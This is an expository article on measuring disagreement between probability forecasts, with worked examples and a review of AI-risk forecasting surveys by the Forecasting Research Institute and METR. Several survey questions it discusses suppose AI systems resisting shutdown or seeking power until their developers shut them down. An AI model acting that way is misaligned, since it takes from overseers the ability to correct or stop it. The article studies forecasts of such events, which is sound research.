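The first term is the average distance between the forecast and what happened, and the second subtracts half the forecast's own spread. A forecaster who believes F expects the first term to equal E L(X, X′), so her uncertainty, defined as her expected penalty, is ½ E L(X, X′).

The proof takes only a few lines. Drawing an outcome from the pool is the same as picking a member at random, according to the weights, and drawing from her forecast. The pool's first term is therefore the average of the members' first terms. When we subtract the pool's penalty from the members' average penalty, the first terms cancel, which leaves

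average penalty − pool's penalty = pool's uncertainty − average uncertainty = D.

The outcome y no longer appears, so the gain from pooling is the same whatever happens.

D can also be calculated from pairs of forecasts. The divergence between two forecasts is the extra penalty a forecaster expects if she states the other person's forecast instead of her own. D is the sum of these divergences over all pairs, each multiplied by both forecasters' weights. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the Brier divergence is 0.4², or 0.16. If each forecaster has a weight of one half, D is 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.04.

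The pool beats the average member, but not necessarily the best one. In the table, the 50% forecaster beats the pool if the event happens, and the 10% forecaster beats it if the event doesn't. More disagreement also doesn't always improve the pool. If a third person joins and says 99%, D rises from 0.04 to 0.13 and the pool rises to 53%. If the event then doesn't happen, the pool scores 0.28, much worse than the 0.09 it would have scored without her. Adding members who disagree helps only if they are nearly as accurate as the others.

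### Forecasts of dates

For dates and costs, the CRPS divergence between two forecasts is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

where F(x) and G(x) are the chances that each forecaster gives to a value of x or less. The result is in years or dollars. The table uses Krüger's formulas for bell-shaped (normal) distributions and gives three pairs of forecasters equal weights.

| Central dates | Standard deviations | Average uncertainty | Disagreement | Pool's uncertainty |
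|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 and 2042 | 3 years each | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 2032 and 2042 | 10 years each | 5.6 years | 0.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 2037 and 2037 | 3 and 10 years | 3.7 years | 0.2 years | 3.9 years |

In each of the first two rows, the two forecasters' medians are ten years apart. Disagreement accounts for half of the pool's uncertainty when both forecasters are fairly sure of their dates, but only about a tenth when both are very unsure, because their distributions then mostly overlap. In the third row the medians are the same, but the forecasters still disagree about how sure anyone can be.

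Measuring disagreement between forecasts that include a chance of "never" requires a final year, as scoring them does, and the choice of year affects the result. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of never and another gives 60%. After the last date either thinks possible, their cumulative probability curves stay 0.4 apart, so each extra year before the cut-off adds 0.4² = 0.16 years to the divergence. Two studies with different final years can therefore report different amounts of disagreement for identical beliefs.

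When a survey asks only for percentiles, the suitable score is the quantile score. It is not a kernel score, and its divergence between two forecasters depends on which one comes first. An analyst can instead fit a full distribution through each person's percentiles and use the CRPS, but the shape of the fitted tails is then partly the analyst's choice.

### Within groups and between them

Applying the identity twice, first to the forecasters within each group and then to the groups' pooled forecasts, shows whether a dispute is mainly between two groups or inside them. Total disagreement is the average disagreement within the groups plus the disagreement between their pooled forecasts.

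Suppose three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, and three superforecasters say 2%, 8% and 20%. These answers are invented, but their medians match METR's 20% and 8%. The pooled forecast is 30% for the experts, 10% for the superforecasters and 20% overall. Disagreement is 0.047 among the experts and 0.006 among the superforecasters, an average of 0.026. Each group's pooled forecast differs from the overall one by 0.1, so disagreement between the groups is 0.1², or 0.01, and the total is 0.036. Only 28% of the disagreement is between the groups, and most of the rest comes from the expert who said 60%. Someone who saw only the medians might think the disagreement was mainly between the groups.

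Even that 28% could be due to chance. There are ten ways to divide these six people into two groups of three, and three of those divisions produce a gap between the averages at least as large as the real one. Analysts can run this reshuffling test on any panel, and it is most needed for small groups, such as METR's eight experts.

Measured disagreement also depends on how the groups are weighted. If one group has a share w of the total weight, the between-group part is w(1 − w) times the squared gap between the two pools. With equal weights, that factor is 0.25. If everyone has one vote and the experts make up a tenth of the panel, it is 0.09, so the dispute looks much smaller even though the forecasts are the same. Equal group weights make sense for measuring how far two communities differ, while one vote per person makes more sense for describing the whole panel.

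### Measures from the log score

The log score's divergence, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra log penalty that someone expects for stating another person's forecast instead of their own. It isn't symmetric. Someone who believes 10% expects an extra penalty of 0.37 for saying 50%, but the penalty is 0.51 if the two forecasts are swapped. Like the log-odds gap, the divergence can be infinite if someone says 0%. Waghmare and Ziegel have shown that, under a technical condition, kernel scores are the only proper scores with symmetric divergences.

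The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each forecaster to the pool. It also equals the pool's uncertainty minus the forecasters' average uncertainty, both measured with the log score. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, this is 0.611 − 0.509, or 0.102. Krüger shows that uncertainty splits this way under every proper score. But under the log score, the gain from pooling depends on the outcome. In this example, it is 0.29 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

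On the log scale, disagreement also can't be expressed sensibly as a share of the uncertainty about a date, because that uncertainty depends on the unit of time. A forecast spread evenly over half a year has an uncertainty of −0.69 if the unit is a year and +1.79 if the unit is a month. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the disagreement, is the same in both units, so its share of the total changes with the unit. If two forecasts don't overlap at all, the divergence is the same whether they are one year apart or thirty.

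The choice of score can also change which forecast is at the centre of the panel, meaning the one with the smallest average divergence from the members' forecasts. For kernel scores, this is the linear pool. For the log score, it is either the linear pool or the logarithmic pool, depending on the direction in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence is measured. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, so it combines forecasts of 10% and 50% into 25%, whereas the linear pool gives 30%.

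### Wasserstein distance and peer scores

The Wasserstein distance between two forecasts of a date is the average number of years that probability must move to turn one forecast into the other. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how much more seriously a confident pair of forecasters disagree. It is ten years for both of the pairs above centred on 2032 and 2042, whether their standard deviations are three years or ten.

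The Wasserstein distance also makes a bad score. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) gives the example of a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who honestly spreads her probability evenly over that range expects a distance of 1/3 from the outcome. One who claims that the value will be exactly 0.5 expects only 1/4, so the Wasserstein distance rewards false precision. Under the CRPS, the honest forecaster expects 1/6 and the falsely precise one still expects 1/4. The flaw matters less if the aim is only to describe how far apart two forecasts are, because nobody is then trying to get a good score.

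Mantic proposes measuring disagreement in the units of Metaculus peer scores, which compare each forecaster's log score with the group's average. Before a question resolves, an analyst can calculate each forecaster's peer score under every possible outcome. These scores will all be close to zero if the forecasters agree, but if they disagree, those who gave the actual outcome a higher probability will score higher. The proposed measure is how much peer scores vary across forecasters, averaged over the possible outcomes.

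Forecasters who say 10% and 50% would have peer scores of −116 and +116 if the event happened, and +42 and −42 if it didn't. Averaging over the two outcomes requires a probability that the event happens, and the pool's 30% is a natural choice. The average variance is then about 5,300, and its square root is 73 points. Metaculus users will have a feel for a number like that, but it means little to anyone else. The measure also shares a limitation of the log score, which gives no credit for near misses on dates.

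### When both forecasters think an event is unlikely

The choice of measure matters most for small probabilities. The table compares the disagreement between forecasts of 10% and 50% with the disagreement between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%.

| Measure | 10% and 50% | 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 0.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| Brier disagreement (D) | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
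| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| Peer-score variation | 73 points | 12 points |

Forecasters who say 0.1% and 1% disagree slightly more than forecasters who say 10% and 50% when measured by the log-odds gap, but about 2,000 times less when measured by the Brier score. The Jensen-Shannon and peer-score figures lie in between. Both include the large difference in log scores if the event happens, but give that outcome little weight because its pooled probability is low.

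All of these figures are correct. The Brier figure shows that pooling 0.1% and 1% hardly improves the Brier score. But decisions about safeguards against rare disasters usually depend on the ratio between probabilities, and 1% is ten times 0.1%. For such decisions the disagreement is large, and the log-odds gap reflects it better.

The log-odds gap can also exaggerate disagreement. The gap between one in a million and one in 100,000 is about as large as the gap between 1% and 10%, yet few people can tell such tiny chances apart. A person who types 0.1% may only mean "very unlikely". Before treating a tenfold difference as a real disagreement, a survey organiser should ask the question again in another form, such as "one in how many?", and check that people's answers are consistent.

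### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Many surveys ask only for point forecasts, so economists have often used the spread of those forecasts as a stand-in for uncertainty. The identity shows that this is risky, because the spread measures disagreement, while average uncertainty may be much larger and may change for other reasons.

In *Consensus and uncertainty in economic prediction* (1987), Zarnowitz and Lambros tested whether the spread of point forecasts can substitute for a direct measure of uncertainty. They used a survey that asked American forecasters for probability distributions as well as point forecasts. The spread of the point forecasts often understated the uncertainty in the distributions, so forecasters can agree closely on a best guess without being confident in it.

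Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain when disagreement can stand in for uncertainty. They divide a forecast error into a part specific to the forecaster and a part caused by shocks that affect everyone, such as an unexpected jump in oil prices. Common shocks that occur after the forecasts are made add to everyone's errors but not to disagreement. Total uncertainty is therefore disagreement plus the expected variability of future common shocks. Disagreement is a reliable guide to uncertainty only if that variability is small or steady, which depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead people are forecasting. Their analysis of distributions from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters supports this.

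Krüger's figures for American inflation fit the same account. He combined a forecast based on the Survey of Professional Forecasters' average with one from a statistical model, and measured their disagreement with a version of the CRPS that covers two inflation indices at once. For the current quarter, disagreement made up 7% of the combined forecast's uncertainty on average, but rose to 47% in late 2008, during the financial crisis, and to 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit. For forecasts a year ahead, the average was 3% and the highest share was 16%. These shares probably understate the role of disagreement among professional forecasters, because averaging the survey had already removed the differences among its respondents.

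Disagreement peaked in 2008 and 2020 because the two forecasts used different information. Survey respondents knew about the crisis that quarter, while the model had only earlier data. The survey correctly predicted lower inflation. The disagreement was therefore a useful warning that one forecast was out of date, but it didn't persist in the forecasts a year ahead.

Rich and Tracy (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, studied individual answers to the European Central Bank's survey and found that disagreement was too weakly linked to uncertainty to be a reliable substitute for it. Kozeniauskas, Orlik and Veldkamp (2017), in *What Are Uncertainty Shocks?*, compared forecaster disagreement with other popular proxies for uncertainty, including expected swings in share prices and differences in firms' earnings. They concluded that these proxies measure different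 things, though they saw some statistical reason to group them together.

Forecasters can also give the same number for incompatible reasons, and every measure discussed so far would put their disagreement at zero. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026) use forecast revisions to infer whether each forecaster thinks demand or supply shocks are driving the economy. Disagreement about the type of shock falls during recessions, unlike disagreement about the numbers themselves. Forecasters who differed from the consensus about the main type of shock also made worse estimates of current inflation.

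Technology forecasts often cover ten years or more, which leaves time for shocks that affect all the forecasts. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they will be right. Most of the solar specialists who doubted in 2008 that panels would ever cost $0.30 per watt made the same mistake, and a survey that used their disagreement to measure uncertainty would have missed this shared error.

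### Why a pool of good forecasts is too cautious

Suppose two forecasters study separate evidence about events that happen half the time. Each says either 20% or 80%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the two pieces of evidence together raise the odds to 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. The linear pool is still 80%, so it is underconfident even though neither forecaster is.

The identity gives the size of the problem. The pool's stated uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus D, while its actual score is their average score minus D. If the members are calibrated, their average uncertainty equals their average score over many questions, so the pool's score is better than its stated uncertainty implies by twice the average disagreement. In this example, the average disagreement is 0.029. The pool's stated uncertainty implies a Brier score of 0.189, but its actual score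 is 0.131, which is 0.058 lower. Krüger proves the result for all kernel scores. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, had already proved it for squared error.

For a date or a cost, one remedy is to shift every distribution to the pool's average before combining them. This "centred" pool keeps the same central forecast but removes the disagreement, which halves the excess spread. Knüppel and Krüger tested it on two statistical forecasts of American inflation from 1976 to 2018. It did no better than the ordinary pool at the shortest horizon. At the four longer horizons it was significantly better in almost every comparison, but the improvement was small. At the longest horizon, the average log score fell from 1.669 to 1.656.

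Disagreement sometimes predicts when the pool is likely to have a large error, and dropping it would then be a mistake. For example, if one forecaster is excellent and the other is poor, an equally weighted pool will be far from the excellent forecast whenever they disagree. Knüppel and Krüger show that disagreement doesn't predict large errors if the weights are the best possible, the forecasts are unbiased and everything follows a normal distribution, but few panels have enough resolved questions to find the best weights.

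Another remedy is to average the members' percentiles instead of their probabilities, so that the combined median date is the average of the members' medians. Krüger finds that when the members are well calibrated, this usually gives a narrower and better calibrated forecast than the linear pool, but the forecast is still too cautious.

These remedies assume that the forecasters' ranges are wide enough, and human experts' ranges often aren't. The energy experts' ranges for 2019 were too narrow, so the extra spread from pooling would have helped. *Forecast combinations* warns that even the linear pool may be overconfident if experts are overconfident and think alike. Whether to widen or narrow the pooled range should therefore depend on the panel's record. An analyst with enough resolved questions can compare the pool's expected score with its actual score. Krüger did this for exchange rates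 and found clear underconfidence for the Canadian dollar and the pound, but not for the euro or the yen.

### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Describe answers to one yes-or-no question | Standard deviation, shown with every answer | One dissenter can dominate it |
| Find out how much pooling helps, or how much of the pool's uncertainty is disagreement | Brier disagreement for events, CRPS disagreement for dates and costs | The Brier version almost vanishes for rare events |
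| Compare beliefs about a rare disaster | Gap in log-odds | Answers of 0% make it infinite, and tiny probabilities may be careless |
| Say how many years apart two date forecasts are | Wasserstein distance | It leaves out how much the forecasts overlap |
| Compare two communities | Between-group disagreement with equal group weights | Small groups can differ by chance |

An analyst should choose the measure before seeing the forecasts. The difference between 0.1% and 1% looks trivial under some respectable measures and enormous under others, so an analyst who chose afterward could pick the one that gave the result they wanted. Publishing each person's full forecast, anonymously if necessary, lets readers apply a different measure. It also lets them see whether a moderate average comes from many moderate people or from two camps, which they can't tell from any single number.

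## Finding out what forecasters disagree about

A measure of disagreement shows how far apart forecasters are, but not why. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe early results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. Uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. For example, when asked what share of new drug sales in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered, a quarter of the experts gave a median of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The experts' professions explain very little of the disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found 32 statistically significant differences, compared with the 20 or so that chance alone would produce.

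### Disagreements that aren't real

Some disagreements disappear once everyone reads the question in the same way. In a 2023 project on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute used a question that depended partly on whether AI systems could resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. A reader pointed out that this could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud companies or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people who agree about AI could therefore answer 40% and 5% because they read the question differently.

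"Catastrophe" causes similar trouble. In that project, the word meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked only about extinction, which they defined as a population below 5,000. Forecasts from the two studies aren't comparable, although a headline could call either one "the risk from AI".

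Forecasters may also assume different conditions. Suppose two people agree that electric cars have a 60% chance of outselling petrol cars in some country by 2035 if subsidies continue, and a 20% chance if they end. One assumes the subsidies will continue and says 60%. The other thinks there is a 50% chance they will continue and says 40%. If the first person simply hadn't thought about subsidies, the gap will close as soon as someone mentions them. If she has thought about them and is sure they will continue, the two disagree about the future of the subsidies.

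The probability someone gives may not reflect a stable belief either. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when people were asked to answer in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Two groups could therefore seem to disagree enormously only because they answered in different formats.

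### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

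Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster can predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and also give her a 90% chance of winning the election. In the same way, suppose an expert believes that the chance of rapid progress is p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect is

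s = pa + (1 − p)b.

If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance (p), and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens (a) and 20% to see it where there is none (b), she should answer 36%. If she answers 23%, the same values of a and b imply that she gives rapid progress only a 4% chance. If a is 60% and b is 5%, that answer implies a 33% chance. The survey didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover her probability from her answer.

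Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, which the institute used, it is the average of the possible shares, or 36% in the first example. Under absolute error it is the median, which is 20% because she thinks the lower share is more likely. Few people would work out which answer scores best in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to more than three pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

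The critics also complained that nobody could choose less progress than the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If some people did think that, part of the disagreement was about what AI could do in 2025.

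The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by saying that people may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. In that case it could never score a plain probability, but it could still count the panel's votes. The researchers added that predicting the panel's verdict separates a stubborn panellist's opinion from his colleagues' conclusions. They also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of their main findings.

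This is a good reason to ask for the vote share, but not to call it a probability. The correction also can't show what each respondent meant. One critic suggested asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The first answer would show what the experts believe, and researchers could score the second.

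### Asking what would change a forecast

Once forecasters are answering the same question, an interviewer can find out what their disagreement depends on by asking for conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event has or hasn't happened. In an invented example, an optimist and a sceptic disagree about whether most new battery cars sold in 2045 will use solid-state cells. The interviewer picks an indicator question that will resolve much sooner, such as whether carmakers will sell at least 100,000 cars with such cells in 2030. Each forecaster gives a probability that the answer is yes, then a forecast for 2045 if it is yes and another if it is no.

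| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 100,000 sales in 2030 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Forecast for 2045 if yes | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Forecast for 2045 if no | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Forecast for 2045 now | 42% | 10% | 32 points |

The last row has to be consistent with the others. If U is the event in 2045 and c is a "yes" on the indicator, then

P(U) = P(c) × P(U if c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U if not c).

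To be consistent, the optimist's forecast for 2045 must equal 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 42%. If she had given 30%, she would have to change at least one of her four answers.

McCaslin and colleagues asked people only for their forecast of U if the indicator happens, since the formula gives the forecast if it doesn't. Their survey software then checked that P(c) × P(U if c) was below P(U). A forecaster fails this check if she gives U a 3% chance, the indicator a 20% chance, and U a 30% chance if the indicator happens. Her answers put the chance of both events at 6%, twice her chance of U alone, and imply a negative chance of U if the indicator doesn't happen. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the software asked them to revise their answers.

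The condition in a conditional forecast doesn't have to cause the outcome. Sales of 100,000 cars might lead to wider adoption by making the cells cheaper, or they might only show that the cells work. Either would be a good reason to raise the forecast for 2045.

### How much an answer is worth

The value of information of an indicator question is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change her forecast. McCaslin and colleagues measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the extra log penalty she would expect if she learned the answer and kept her old forecast anyway. They average this over the two possible answers, weighted by her own probabilities for them. An equivalent formula uses her uncertainty under the log score,

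H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The value of information is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have left:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U if c)) + (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U if not c))].

A question can remove at most all of a forecaster's current uncertainty, so its largest possible value is H(P(U)). Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the "percentage of maximum", which is easier to interpret. In the battery example, the optimist's uncertainty is 0.680 now and would average 0.573 after the 2030 sales figures, so the question would remove about 16% of it on average. For the sceptic, the figure is 14%.

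An indicator can be alarming and still have no value if it wouldn't change a person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a set of data and code from the 2023 project, includes the example of Eve, who gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% if it happened, so the value of information is zero.

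McCaslin and colleagues also use the value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question should change the disagreement between two forecasters. A simple version is the present gap minus the average gap after the answer is known, in percentage points. The optimist and the sceptic disagree about how likely the indicator is, so an analyst has to choose a probability for it. If the analyst uses the average of their probabilities, 40%, the later gap is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10, or 18 points. The sales figures should therefore narrow the 32-point gap by 14 points.

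A question can be very informative and still not reduce the expected gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose both forecasters give an even chance that solid-state cells will pass a tough durability test. The optimist's forecast would move to 70% if they pass and 14% if they fail, and the sceptic's to 15% and 5%. The test result would remove 25% of the optimist's uncertainty, more than the sales figures would. But the gap would be 55 points if the cells pass and 9 if they fail, which averages to 32, the same as the gap now.

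This holds whenever two people agree on the indicator's probability. Each person's current forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, so the gap can't shrink on average, though it may still shrink after one of the answers. A question can be expected to narrow a dispute only if the two sides predict its answer differently.

### Better questions from interviews

From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions about AI risk than forecasting websites do. They spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. The researchers drew these events as a "conditional tree", a diagram that branches on whether each event happens. A separate team turned the events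 into 75 forecasting questions.

Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then rated 13 of these questions and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site. Among questions resolving by 2030, the ones from interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

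Even the best questions removed only a small part of the raters' uncertainty. The highest-scoring question for 2030, at 3.55% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of some important part of life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

One forecaster accounts for most of that 3.55%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of the extinction risk they saw therefore came through that one event, which gave the question a score of 25%. The other seven scores average about 0.5%. Leaving out this forecaster's answer would reduce the advantage from ninefold to about sixfold.

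The selection method also favoured the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues had picked most of the 13 because they did well in an earlier round of quick ratings, partly by the same eight people. They picked the website questions mainly for popularity, and people often forecast a question because they care about it for its own sake. The websites had 265 suitable questions, and the most informative of them might have done much better than the ten most popular. The study is therefore good evidence that looking for informative questions is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the search requires two dozen interviews and a team of question writers.

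Nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds in the way they predict. In July 2023, the eight raters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. When seven of them answered another survey in early 2024, the average was 0.94%, mainly because two had raised their forecasts about fourfold. None of the indicator questions was due to resolve until 2030, so something else had changed their forecasts, perhaps the news or the exercise itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

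The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI and who, on average, put the chance of extinction at 17%. The most informative question for these experts was whether there would still be no "aligned" artificial general intelligence by 2070. Such a system would have broad abilities and do well on tests of whether it behaves as intended. If there were none, the experts would on average multiply their risk forecast by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system as a sign that there would be no such powerful AI of any kind. The two groups' forecasts would therefore move further apart, because the groups disagree about what else would probably be true if there were no aligned system.

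In the early 2024 survey, the superforecasters considered every combination of four of their top questions: the loss of access to important parts of life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction, an AI disaster that kills more than a million people, and an AI system that seeks power until its developers shut it down. If all four events happened, the superforecasters would multiply their forecast by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still below the 17% that the experts gave when none of these events had happened.

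The experts expected to learn little by 2030. Based on their answers, questions about that year scored an average of 0.6% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070. Only four to six experts answered each question, so both figures are rough.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views. The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

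For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

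The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that drop was partly unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. Such a lack of movement may also be common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked on adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

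The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had reached a certain level of autonomy, including the ability to resist shutdown. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

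Some questions were more informative to individuals than this suggests. At least half of each group had a question that removed 5–10% or more of their uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant whose forecast starts at 25% and who gives an event a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Even changes this large help to close the gap between the two groups only if the groups predict different answers. The small effect of the METR question is therefore evidence that the dispute is mostly not about what will happen by 2030, though 22 people may have missed a better question.

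Participants in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people would assume that trusted colleagues had seen surprising new evidence, rather than just follow the group. But if everyone waits for colleagues to change their minds, a question like this can't identify the evidence that would first persuade those colleagues.

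Most of the disagreement seems to be about later events. The groups differed over how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field and how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI and how well society will respond to the danger.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

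The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years than about the period to 2100. Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a population fall of at least half, or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon serious harm would come. But the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, so these figures can't separate the effect of the longer period from that of the broader definition of harm.

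Some sceptics also considered their own low forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% risk counted as high for the group, and another wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. People who hold that view could decide what to do about AI without first agreeing on a probability.

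## How far forecasters differ on the speed of AI self-improvement

People who disagree about AI catastrophe may still agree about how quickly AI will improve. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast and then, separately, the chance of several extreme changes in society.

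### What counts as three times as fast

The pilot's main question resolves "yes" only if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024. The last period that could qualify starts in January 2027. When METR compares an older model with a newer one, it assumes a team would have had about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the extra computing power.

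Faster progress counts whatever its cause, so the answer could be "yes" without AI doing any research if companies spent vastly more on chips. But both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected the fastest acceleration in post-training, the work that improves a model after its initial training.

If hardware keeps its old pace, faster algorithmic progress has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physical computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add another threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Tripling that pace means growth of 12³, or 1,728-fold, a year. With hardware still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute 432-fold a year, about five and a half times their old pace on a log scale. A forecaster who pictured AI tripling the speed of algorithmic research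 would therefore have pictured much less than the question required.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace also falls short. Even if that figure applied to effective compute at every leading company, progress in 2027 and 2028 would still have to average three times the 2018–2024 pace, for example by rising steadily from two to four times that pace.

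### Twelve points apart

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If we treat the medians as two equally weighted forecasts, their pooled forecast is 14%. Each median is six percentage points from it, so the Brier disagreement is 0.06², or 0.0036. The table gives the same calculation for the pilot's other main results.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Average uncertainty | Brier disagreement | Log-odds gap |
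|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% | 0.117 | 0.0036 | 1.06 |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% | 0.155 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |
| Each of four extreme social events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% | 0.076 at these limits | At least 0.0077 | At least 3.8 |

On the first question, disagreement makes up only 3% of the pool's uncertainty. The median expert and the median superforecaster were both far from sure, and their own uncertainty affects the Brier score much more than the difference between their forecasts does. The disagreement looks larger when measured by the log-odds gap, because the experts' odds were nearly three times the superforecasters'.

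These figures describe a typical member of each group and leave out the spread within the group. METR warns that some of its aggregates are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. We would need the individual answers to tell whether the dispute is between experts and superforecasters or mostly among experts.

### If AI beats human researchers

The pilot also asked for forecasts assuming that AI systems do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%, and the Brier disagreement fell by a factor of more than 20. METR concludes that seeing whether AI becomes competitive on such projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

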